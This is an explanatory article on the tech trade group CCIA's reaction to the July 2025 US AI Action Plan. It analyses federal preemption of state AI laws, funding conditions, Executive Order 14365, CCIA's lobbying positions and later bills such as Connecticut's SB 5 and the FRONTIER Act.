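# CCIA's reaction to America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

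## CCIA, the AI Action Plan and state AI laws

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a Washington-based trade group for large technology companies. On 23 July 2025 it issued a short press release welcoming the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a set of recommendations for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. The plan recommends that federal agencies limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules may undermine the funding's purpose. CCIA campaigns for a single national AI law that would override state AI laws.

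CCIA is a not-for-profit body founded in 1972 that also has offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It says its members employ more than 1.6 million people and invest over $100 billion in research and development. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Computer & Communications Industry Association* listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta among those members. Amazon, Google and Meta train large models, Amazon and Google also rent computing power to other developers, Apple builds AI into its devices, and Intel makes chips. A single state AI law can therefore affect several of CCIA's biggest members.

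CCIA lobbies federal, state and European officials, challenges laws in court and publishes economic studies. Its press statements play a smaller role, giving members a common position that no single company has to sign and that journalists can quote and officials can file. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) reprinted CCIA's statement on the plan a day later, alongside comments from fifteen others. Such statements are deliberately brief, so an omission is weak evidence of what the members think.

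### Preemption and the failed moratorium

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can choose how much state law to preempt.

Suppose Congress required every chatbot to tell users at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a machine. One state already has a weaker law that requires disclosure only when a user asks, and another has a stricter law that requires a reminder every hour. Floor preemption would make the federal rule a minimum, overriding the weaker law but leaving the stricter one in force. Full preemption would override both laws and bar either state from adding rules on the matter. A company serving the whole country would then have one rule to follow, and people in the stricter state would lose their hourly reminder.

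Congress could also stop the states from enforcing their laws without writing a federal rule in their place, which was the idea behind the moratorium that CCIA supported. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the year's main budget bill. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. So Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws to stay eligible for additional funds from the $42.5 billion federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program.

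There was also a dispute over how much of that fund was at stake. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the revised text still held $42 billion hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the measure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

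### The plan's text on state laws

The 28-page AI Action Plan appeared three weeks later. *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts over 90 federal policy actions in it, under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The actions are recommendations to federal agencies. The plan is not a statute or regulation and does not by itself bind any state. President Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, on ideological bias in AI systems, AI exports and data centers, but none dealt with state AI laws.

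The plan addresses state AI laws near the start of its first pillar, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". According to the full text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the federal government should not direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but should leave states free to enact "prudent" laws that do not restrict innovation too much.

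The plan's funding provision recommends that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, work with every agency that has "AI-related discretionary funding programs". "Discretionary" most naturally means that an agency has some latitude in awarding the money, rather than having to follow a formula set by statute. Each agency is to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when it makes a funding decision, and to limit the funding if the state's AI rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". All of this must be "consistent with applicable law". Agencies would decide award by award, as the plan contains no list of offending states and no automatic cut-off.

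The other recommended action is for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television, to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. The recommendation goes no further than the evaluation, though a finding of interference would be the obvious first step towards trying to preempt state laws. Lawyers doubted that such an attempt would succeed. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that the FCC has no authority over social media, which makes it hard to see how it would have authority over AI. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, could think of two kinds of state rule that the FCC might preempt: rules on labelling AI-generated election ads, since the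 FCC regulates broadcast advertising, and limits on where companies may put AI-related telecommunications equipment.

The funding provision depends largely on two terms that the plan does not define, "burdensome" and "prudent". Read strictly, the test in the OMB action is fairly narrow, because it links the state's rules to the particular award. A law against copying singers' voices, for example, would hardly hinder a grant for university computing. But "regulatory climate" could cover everything a state has enacted, and "may hinder" is easy to satisfy. The exception for "prudent" laws does not help much, since the plan has no criteria for prudence and names nobody to judge it. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that Colorado's broad law on algorithmic bias would probably fail a federal review. It was unclear whether a narrow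 law, such as Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act protecting musicians from voice cloning, would also draw attention.

The second undefined term is "AI-related", which determines how much funding is at stake. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told Bloomberg Government that the provision would be "pretty narrow" if agencies applied it only to genuine AI programs, but "a much larger cudgel" if they counted things like broadband funding. Five months later, the administration targeted broadband funding.

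### Objections and reasons

Venzke of the ACLU argued, in the statement that Iyer reprinted, that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress" just after the Senate had rejected the same approach 99 to 1. The ACLU also objected that states would lose the means to protect people from biased AI systems in employment, education, health care and policing. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy organisation, argued that the plan was too vague for states to tell which of their laws counted as burdensome or which federal funds were at risk, and that states had to be free to act for as long as Congress did not. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* reported that more than 140 groups, including unions, artists and educators, wrote to Trump in similar terms.

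The ACLU's objection raises the legal question of who may set conditions on federal money. The Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, which may attach conditions to the money. An agency that adds a condition needs some basis for it in the statute that created the program. Venzke compared conditions to the terms of a contract, saying that a state has to know them when it accepts for the bargain to be fair. He told Bloomberg Government that new conditions on existing agreements "could run into serious constitutional issues". Goodman thought that conditions on new money for AI infrastructure, such as data centers and power generation, would probably survive a challenge. The phrase "consistent with applicable law" is therefore an important limit on agencies. Where a statute already fixes the grounds for an award, it may leave the agency no room to act.

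The administration's plan defends the funding provision by arguing that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal, and that federal money achieves less in a state whose rules obstruct the projects it pays for. The Attorney General later added another argument in the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which quotes Trump on the "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and the trouble it causes, particularly for start-ups. "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for differing state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, made the same patchwork argument for the funding provision, which he called consistent with the moratorium that Congress had considered.

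These reasons support different policies. The point about waste is sound, but it justifies withholding an award only where a state's rules interfere with that award. The broader patchwork argument supports a national rule, which only Congress can enact with any permanence. Thierer accepted this and wanted Congress to pass either a moratorium or formal preemption. He warned that a later administration could easily undo much of what this one was doing by executive action.

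### Executive Order 14365

Congress did not oblige. An attempt to get a similar framework into the annual defense bill failed in December 2025, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Simon, Levi and colleagues, in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, trace the order in part to the July plan. It turned the plan's loose recommendation into assignments, most of them with deadlines:

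- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce or as already preempted by federal rules.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that picks out the "onerous" ones.
- Commerce also had 90 days to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, meaning the money left over once a state has paid for its main broadband construction.
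- Other agencies were to assess whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state either not enacting conflicting AI laws or agreeing not to enforce them while it receives the money.

"Onerous" is a little stronger than the earlier "burdensome". At a minimum, the evaluation must cover laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order also names subjects it would leave to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. That list applies only to the federal legislation that the order asks White House advisers to draft, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

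BEAD is not really an AI program, but Simon and colleagues suggest that the administration chose it because AI systems depend on fast networks and because withholding this money would put the most pressure on states. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications* quotes wording that applies the ineligibility only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The Skadden lawyers expected courts to test the funding conditions against the Constitution's Spending Clause. They also told clients to keep obeying state laws, because the order does not suspend or invalidate any of them.

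Attorney General Pam Bondi created the litigation task force on time, on 9 January 2026. Its "sole responsibility", according to her memo, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. In August the Justice Department sided with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its federal lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In November, Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) described a second Justice Department task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

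The funding side has moved far more slowly. About $21 billion of BEAD money, roughly half the program, is left over. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was due to issue guidance by 11 March 2026 on how states could spend it and which states might be ineligible. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026), the agency postponed the guidance days before the deadline, citing the volume of comments. In June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised it for "this summer".

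On 3 September, NTIA announced a new round of construction funding for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the announcement gave no figure for the round. NTIA left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", and a day later it said this guidance would not come right away, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. On 30 September, states were still waiting and six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were pressing for an answer, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

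So the delay has held up non-deployment money for states in general, whatever their AI laws. The order penalizes states by withholding non-deployment funds, so each dollar that NTIA moves into construction leaves less to withhold.

In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that states were regulating AI more six months after the order, while Congress was stalled, though many lawmakers had dropped sweeping bills in favour of targeted ones. Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic bias, which Null had expected to fail a federal review. The administration still singled it out in a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. California, New York and Illinois now all have laws on the most powerful AI models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident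 reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 1 December, Jones (2026) announced the latest edition of CCIA's own tally of state activity in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, and noted that interest in regulation was bipartisan.

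## What CCIA's statement praised and what it left out

CCIA published its release the day the plan came out and wrote in the headline that the plan "includes several CCIA-identified goals for AI competitiveness". The release contains an unsigned summary of the plan, a reminder that CCIA had filed comments in March, and a two-sentence quotation from Josh Landau, its Senior Counsel for Innovation Policy (CCIA, 2025).

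CCIA mentioned state laws only in the unsigned summary, which said the plan instructs Washington to curb "overly restrictive AI regulations at the state and federal level". This is a loose paraphrase, since the plan makes recommendations and its funding provision would limit a state's federal money while leaving its regulations in force. The release doesn't mention the funding provision. CCIA used the words "overly restrictive" without quotation marks, so it evidently accepted that some state rules go too far.

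Landau's quotation, the part of the statement meant for the press, did not mention state laws. Iyer's collection of reactions reprinted the quotation without the summary, so its readers saw nothing from CCIA about state laws.

The summary's complaint about federal regulations seems weak given what CCIA wrote three months later. The plan had recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ask the public which federal regulations were holding AI back, and OSTP did so in September. In CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), Landau replied that CCIA had not identified any specific regulation already in effect that harmed AI development. He was worried about proposed federal rules, bills in Congress and the growing number of state laws. By CCIA's account, the states were a bigger problem than existing federal rules, which makes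 it more noticeable that Landau's July quotation didn't mention the states.

### Landau's four merits

Landau argued that American companies must be able to compete, both for economic reasons and to protect privacy, national security and democratic values. He highlighted the plan's removal of barriers to AI infrastructure and exports, the role it gives to open-source models, and its frameworks for AI security.

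His description of the infrastructure measures is accurate. Federal agencies normally have to review the environmental effects of projects they approve, and the plan recommends exempting many data center projects from detailed review. According to the text in AGORA, the plan would also open a fast-track permitting process to more data centers, explore a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, cut back rules under the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws, and offer federal land for construction. Nearly all of this is deregulation, except for a recommendation to keep technology from foreign adversaries out of the infrastructure. In October CCIA warned that a forthcoming import control of this kind could make American data centers more expensive and harder to build if the Commerce Department designed it poorly.

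The plan's export measures fit Landau's description less well, because they mostly offer exporters help. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software and applications, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. Elsewhere the plan calls for tighter controls, including location checks on advanced chips, closer monitoring in countries where buyers may divert them, and new restrictions on components of chipmaking equipment. These recommendations conflict with Axios's description of looser export controls as a key part of the plan.

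In December, CCIA (2025) expressed reservations about how the export program would work, advising the Commerce Department against rigid consortium structures and a focus on a small group of countries. It wanted financing for a wider range of markets and pressure on foreign governments to remove barriers to digital trade. The plan's section on exporting American AI does not address those barriers, although they restrict AI exports most directly.

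On open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, Landau said only that the plan "notes" their important role. The plan goes somewhat further. It recommends making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get, partly by developing a financial market where they could buy it without long contracts. It also recommends that the Commerce Department encourage small businesses to adopt open models. These measures support open-source development, but they do not remove any regulation or shield developers from state liability laws. Liability had been one of CCIA's main complaints about a New York bill the month before.

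For security, the plan recommends a center for sharing information about threats to AI systems, federal guidance on AI vulnerabilities, standards for responding when AI systems fail, and revised Defense Department frameworks for responsible AI. These measures add to the government's work but would place few direct duties on CCIA's members, because much of that work is guidance and coordination.

Infrastructure is therefore the only one of the four merits that is mainly deregulatory. Infrastructure and exports also had the most immediate force, because Trump issued executive orders on them, which bind federal agencies while the plan does not, as IAPP's *AI in every home* explains. Open-source models and security were relatively uncontroversial. In the statement that Iyer reprinted, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the plan "highly unbalanced" and objected to its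 treatment of the states, but he welcomed its support for open models and its attention to security.

### The March priorities

When CCIA said the plan contained several of its goals, it was referring to the comments it filed on 15 March 2025, the last day of a public consultation that the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran for OSTP. CCIA's July release names the recipients as OSTP and NIST, the government's standards institute, but its March announcement correctly names NSF. In that announcement, CCIA (2025) summarized its comments as six priorities, which the table compares with the plan and the July release.

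| CCIA's priority in March | Did the plan meet it? | Did CCIA claim it in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient AI infrastructure | Largely: faster permits, federal land and measures to expand the power grid | Yes, in Landau's quotation |
| Balanced export controls and trade policy | Partly: help for exporters, but tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Only the promotion of exports |
| A unified national approach to AI policy | Partly: pressure on states through funding and a review by the FCC, but no national law | Not by name; the summary mentions limits on state and federal regulation |
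| Access to data, including support for fair use | Mostly not: measures on scientific and government data, but nothing on copyright | No |
| Privacy protection that does not stifle AI | Mostly not: passing references to privacy, but no general policy | No; Landau mentions privacy only as a reason for US companies to compete |
| Protection for open-source development | Partly: practical support, but no legal protection | Yes, in Landau's quotation |

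"Several" fairly describes this record. Landau claimed progress on infrastructure, exports and open source, and added security, which was not among the March priorities. The overlap is weak evidence of CCIA's influence, however, because many other organizations had also asked for faster permits and support for exports. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official consultation page, holds 10,068 responses. Claiming credit was also common. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, found many of the Chamber's March principles in the plan.

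The statement's most important omission concerns fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. AI developers rely on it when they train models on unlicensed books, articles and images. In its October filing, CCIA called fair use "foundational to the ability to create AI models at all". It argued that a developer could never find all the owners, because copyright covers even emails and online videos from the moment someone creates them. It added that paying just a tenth of a cent per work would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

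That figure assumes at least ten billion works. It is also small next to the "hundreds of billions of dollars" that Meta, a CCIA member, said it was investing in infrastructure. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of praise the White House published the next day, includes Meta's statement. The difficulty of finding the owners is the better argument. CCIA made a related point when it said that the cost of running such a licensing system would use up the money it raised.

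Trump sided with the industry on copyright at the plan's launch, saying that a successful AI program could not be expected to pay for every article or book it learned from. CCIA quoted the remark in October, citing a Politico story headlined "Trump derides copyright and state rules in AI Action Plan launch". Trump had spoken about two of CCIA's main concerns, copyright and state rules, on the day of the release, but CCIA's statement on the plan used neither remark. The plan was also limited in what it could have done about fair use, since the doctrine is part of a statute and courts decide how it applies.

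### How other trade groups responded

CCIA's reaction can be compared with those of three other business groups: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies of all kinds, and the technology groups NetChoice and TechNet. Only the Chamber attacked state laws outright. Its chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, said the plan would fix a regulatory landscape "hobbled by conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025), but even he did not mention withholding money from states.

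NetChoice was more enthusiastic than CCIA about deregulation in general. It praised cutting "red tape" and the plan's review of investigations the Federal Trade Commission opened under President Biden, but it did not mention state laws. TechNet welcomed the removal of "regulatory barriers to innovation" but did not specify whose barriers it meant.

In its own March comments, TechNet had asked for federal guardrails that would preempt state rules. NetChoice later called the "growing patchwork of state laws" one of the greatest risks to American dominance in AI, and applauded Trump's December order against such laws. A technology group could therefore want preemption and still leave state laws out of its response to the plan, as both did in July. CCIA was slightly more explicit than either group because it mentioned state regulation in its summary.

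CCIA was also cooler in tone. NetChoice and the Chamber applauded the plan, and TechNet said it "strongly supports" it. Landau neither thanked Trump nor endorsed the plan as a whole, and said only that it "includes elements" he considered important. That may be why the White House left CCIA out of its collection, which quotes more than 50 companies and organizations. These include the Chamber, NetChoice, TechNet and several other technology associations, CCIA members Amazon and Meta, and American Beverage, the soft drinks association. But the White House gave no criteria for its choices, and it may simply have overlooked a short release.

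### The silence on the funding provision

CCIA's release neither endorsed nor criticized the funding provision, and no staff comment on it has surfaced in press coverage from July or August 2025. Reporters quoted other organizations. StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* quoted the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, along with the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. For an industry view, Axios quoted Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who warned that a "50-state patchwork" could kill innovation. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quoted Chamber of Progress, another trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google.

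Some critics blamed the whole industry for the provision. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress, an advocacy group, called it a "zombie AI moratorium" and accused "Big Tech" of getting around Congress after the Senate's vote. CCIA's release doesn't support that charge, because it shows only how CCIA described the plan after the administration published it.

CCIA's silence may have been tacit approval. It had supported the moratorium, and the Senate's version also worked through federal funding. Five weeks before the plan, CCIA (2025) also urged New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the RAISE Act, a bill on the most powerful AI models, arguing that it would make developers liable for things other people did with their tools. In July, CCIA described the plan's approach to state regulation without criticizing it.

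Yet a supporter could easily have endorsed the funding provision in a sentence. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group whose statement is in the White House's collection, did so by saying that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be "better positioned for federal support". CCIA's remark about limiting regulation is much less specific and could equally refer to the funding provision, the FCC review or a future federal law.

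Another interpretation is that CCIA wanted Congress to act instead. It had asked for a unified national approach in March, and in October it urged the administration to work with Congress on preemption. The funding provision was a poor substitute because companies would still have to obey the laws of any state that lost money. It was also unpredictable. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that the moratorium had at least been clear, whereas the plan created "an arbitrary standard" that could put any discretionary grant at risk. CCIA complains about legal uncertainty and might well share that concern.

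But CCIA's July release did not mention Congress either. A short statement from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, both praised the plan and called on Congress to codify it. Preferring legislation also does not imply opposing the funding provision. Thierer of the R Street Institute wanted both, and CCIA could have as well.

CCIA's July statement also left out fair use, although CCIA considered it essential to building AI models and had asked for support on it in March. This is another reason not to assume that its silence about funding reflects a considered position.

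The division of work within CCIA may also have played a part. Landau handles innovation policy, while other staff follow state legislation. In October 2025, two of them, Aodhan Downey and Kyle Sepe, criticized California's and New York's measures on advanced AI in CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*. They noted, for example, that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York but 15 days in California. They warned of "a medley of compliance burdens", but did not suggest using federal funding to reduce them.

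The July release indicates that CCIA welcomed parts of the plan and accepted the aim of limiting state AI rules that it considered too restrictive. The release does not show whether CCIA wanted agencies to withhold money from states with such rules.

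## CCIA's terms for a national AI law

On 13 May 2025, ten weeks before the AI Action Plan appeared, CCIA (2025) welcomed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had put into its part of the budget bill. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said he was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes" and that a consistent approach would keep American developers competitive abroad.

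However, the moratorium would have stopped a state from enforcing its AI rules even if they matched another state's, so the consistency that Schruers welcomed would have come mostly from states having no AI rules they could enforce.

### The October 2025 comments

In October, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, CCIA set out its terms more fully in comments to OSTP. It argued that each separate legal regime adds to developers' costs, which create a barrier to entry for new companies and divert established companies' money from developing the technology. CCIA called this growing patchwork of legal regimes the most significant effect of state legislation, ahead of the provisions of any particular law.

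Differing state laws could plausibly raise compliance costs, but CCIA's filing gave no figure for those costs and did not separate the cost of differences between laws from the cost of regulation itself. Fifty identical strict laws could easily cost a developer more than fifty different lenient ones, and a uniform national law would remove only the costs caused by the differences.

CCIA wanted the White House and Congress to produce a law "at least partially preempting" state rules on AI. Wherever Congress does preempt, CCIA said, the federal law must "fully preempt states from acting". CCIA would therefore accept a law that left some subjects to the states, but not one that let states add their own rules on the subjects it preempted. For instance, if Congress took over safety rules for the developers of large models and left deepfakes to the states, no state could add its own safety rule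 for those developers, but each could still write its own deepfake law.

CCIA rejected floor preemption because it thought a minimum with "no ceiling above" would lead back to the "regulatory morass" that preemption is supposed to prevent. How far that is true depends on how the stricter state laws differ. For instance, a company can meet both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour one by always reporting within 72 hours. It bears the cost of the stricter rule everywhere but needs only one procedure. CCIA's argument is much stronger where states define the same term differently, or where one state requires what another forbids, because a floor would do little to resolve those conflicts.

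The filing left much of the states' power intact. CCIA argued that existing laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer safety, can already deal with most of what AI does. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, likewise wrote of preempting state laws that "specifically target AI". A state could presumably still use its ordinary consumer protection law against an AI company.

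CCIA's account of the harm contains some tension, though. It told OSTP that it had identified no harmful regulation already in effect, then criticized privacy rules from California on the next page. The California Privacy Protection Agency had given people a right to opt out of automated processing in "significant" decisions about them, similar to a right in European data protection law. CCIA called this disruptive because companies gain less from automating a process if people can opt out of it. It was more worried by an earlier draft that required a risk assessment for all AI training. The agency had dropped that requirement, and CCIA called the final version, which covers only systems that make significant decisions about consumers, "more reasonable".

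Timing may explain the discrepancy, since CCIA described the California rules as recently issued and a rule can be final before it takes effect. But CCIA also complained that states were applying existing laws to AI "in potentially disruptive ways", and those laws were already in effect. This complaint is also hard to reconcile with its advice to let existing laws cover AI. In any case, in October 2025 CCIA argued for preemption mainly by predicting what states would do next.

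Elsewhere in the filing, CCIA proposed that the government regularly review its regulations, on the model of the ISO 9000 standards for quality management. It conceded that a minor burden on AI would not justify scrapping a regulation that did significant good overall. Full preemption would override state laws without weighing each one in this way, so useful rules would be lost along with useless ones unless Congress put something similar into the federal law.

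### How many state AI laws?

CCIA told OSTP that it had tracked more than 1,100 proposed state AI laws in the past session and that nearly 200 had passed. In a press release about the filing, CCIA (2025) rounded the number passed up to 200 and said these laws "could" create a patchwork. A month later, Wagener counted 1,134 bills and only 131 enacted laws.

The first total came from CCIA's own tracker. Wagener took his from a page by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a body that serves state lawmakers and their staff. NCSL had last updated the page on 10 July 2025, so it did not include laws that governors signed later, among them California's SB 53 on the most powerful AI models. The data in CCIA's annual report, *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which probably draws on the same tracking as the filing, run to 30 September and include bills carried over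 from 2024.

CCIA did not explain the gap in either document, and the dates probably do not account for all of it. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from the legislation-tracking company MultiState, lists only 136 enacted laws out of 1,136 bills as of late November. CCIA was probably also using a broader definition of an AI law, although it warned OSTP that its list might be incomplete.

A narrow definition changes the count far more. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The forum found 210 of them in 42 states, of which 20 had passed. That is about a tenth of CCIA's number and a better guide to what companies face. CCIA's list of types of state AI measures includes bills to set up task forces and study groups, which it considers beneficial. Even 20 laws could conflict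 badly, but CCIA would have to show that from what the laws require.

### Connecticut's SB 5

While it waited for Congress, CCIA fought state bills individually. It reported submitting testimony, letters or comments on AI bills in 12 states in 2025. In New Hampshire, it helped remove a clause from a chatbot bill that would have let individuals sue. In California, it joined a coalition letter opposing SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. One objection in the letter was that the bill concentrated on large developers, when small companies can also build dangerous models. The point about risk is fair, but it is odd for CCIA to make it, because the association also warns about the burden of compliance on new firms.

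CCIA expected an AI bill in Connecticut in 2026, and it got a broad one. SB 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety", came before a legislative committee on 4 March. CCIA (2026) opposed it on several grounds:

- The definitions were so broad and vague that they could cover customer service chats, productivity software and even safety tools.
- Companies might in effect have to verify users' ages to show that they were complying, which would mean collecting more sensitive personal information.
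- Detailed state rules for AI would soon be out of date and would add to the fragmentation across state lines.

Only the last of these concerns other states' laws. A federal law with the same definitions and the same pressure to verify ages would have the same faults, and full preemption would extend them to the whole country. CCIA wanted less demanding rules as well as uniform ones. But it did not oppose all state regulation. At the same hearing, it supported the aim of SB 4, a consumer privacy bill, and asked only for amendments.

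SB 5 passed by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had threatened to veto earlier AI bills because he feared they would drive technology companies away, so a veto was plausible. NetChoice (2026) asked him to veto SB 5 on 6 May, arguing that it would worsen the patchwork while federal leaders were working on a uniform framework. CCIA did the same a day later. Kyle Sepe, its state policy manager for the region, wrote that "SB 5 risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

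Lamont signed the bill anyway in late May. The law firm Holland & Knight dates the signature to 29 May, while the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) dates it to 27 May. A public ceremony followed on 2 June. Connecticut Senate Democrats' notice of the ceremony presented the law as a response to "federal inaction" on AI and social media, so the argument that a national framework was coming had evidently not persuaded them.

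The law covers AI companions, synthetic media, hiring tools and state agencies' own use of AI, among other things. Its rules on employment decisions are fairly light. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of Holland & Knight write that employers must disclose their use of AI but need not do risk assessments, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination". These duties apply to systems that employers deploy from October 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce most of the law's provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That should matter to CCIA, which had opposed private lawsuits in New Hampshire.

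### Responses to the White House

In late November 2025, Wagener supported the attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill. After that attempt failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. No CCIA statement on the order has surfaced, though one may exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump the day he signed it and added that only Congress could make a national policy permanent. CCIA could have taken the same position while still preferring legislation.

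CCIA did respond on 20 March 2026, when the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was much closer to what CCIA had requested than the funding provision or the executive order, but CCIA's reply was guarded. Schruers said that the framework "underscores the urgency" of American leadership in AI, and asked Congress to work closely with industry experts on "appropriately tailored" legislation. He did not mention preemption or the states. He ended by warning that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge" (CCIA, 2026).

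Schruers did not say whose approach he meant, but he had just been talking about Congress, so the warning probably applied to federal legislation. If so, CCIA would not accept a national law just because it overrode state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill that would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would not have preempted state laws on the use of AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation,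 an AI safety advocacy group, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, a threshold meant for the most powerful systems. Under Section 9(b), states could not create "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and individuals who use AI, and protections for minors (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

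This clause came close to the formula in CCIA's October filing, because it preempted only part of AI regulation but barred states from adding anything new in that part. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill, though this is weak evidence of its position because the office chose whom to quote. CCIA may have had reason to object, since the bill would also regulate developers and some CCIA members train very large models.

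On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that replaces the clause with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. For CCIA the change is close to a reversal, because its members most want Congress to override the strictest state laws. Jones pointed to one of them, an Illinois law that requires some large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. If the federal audit rules were weaker, the Illinois law would presumably stand.

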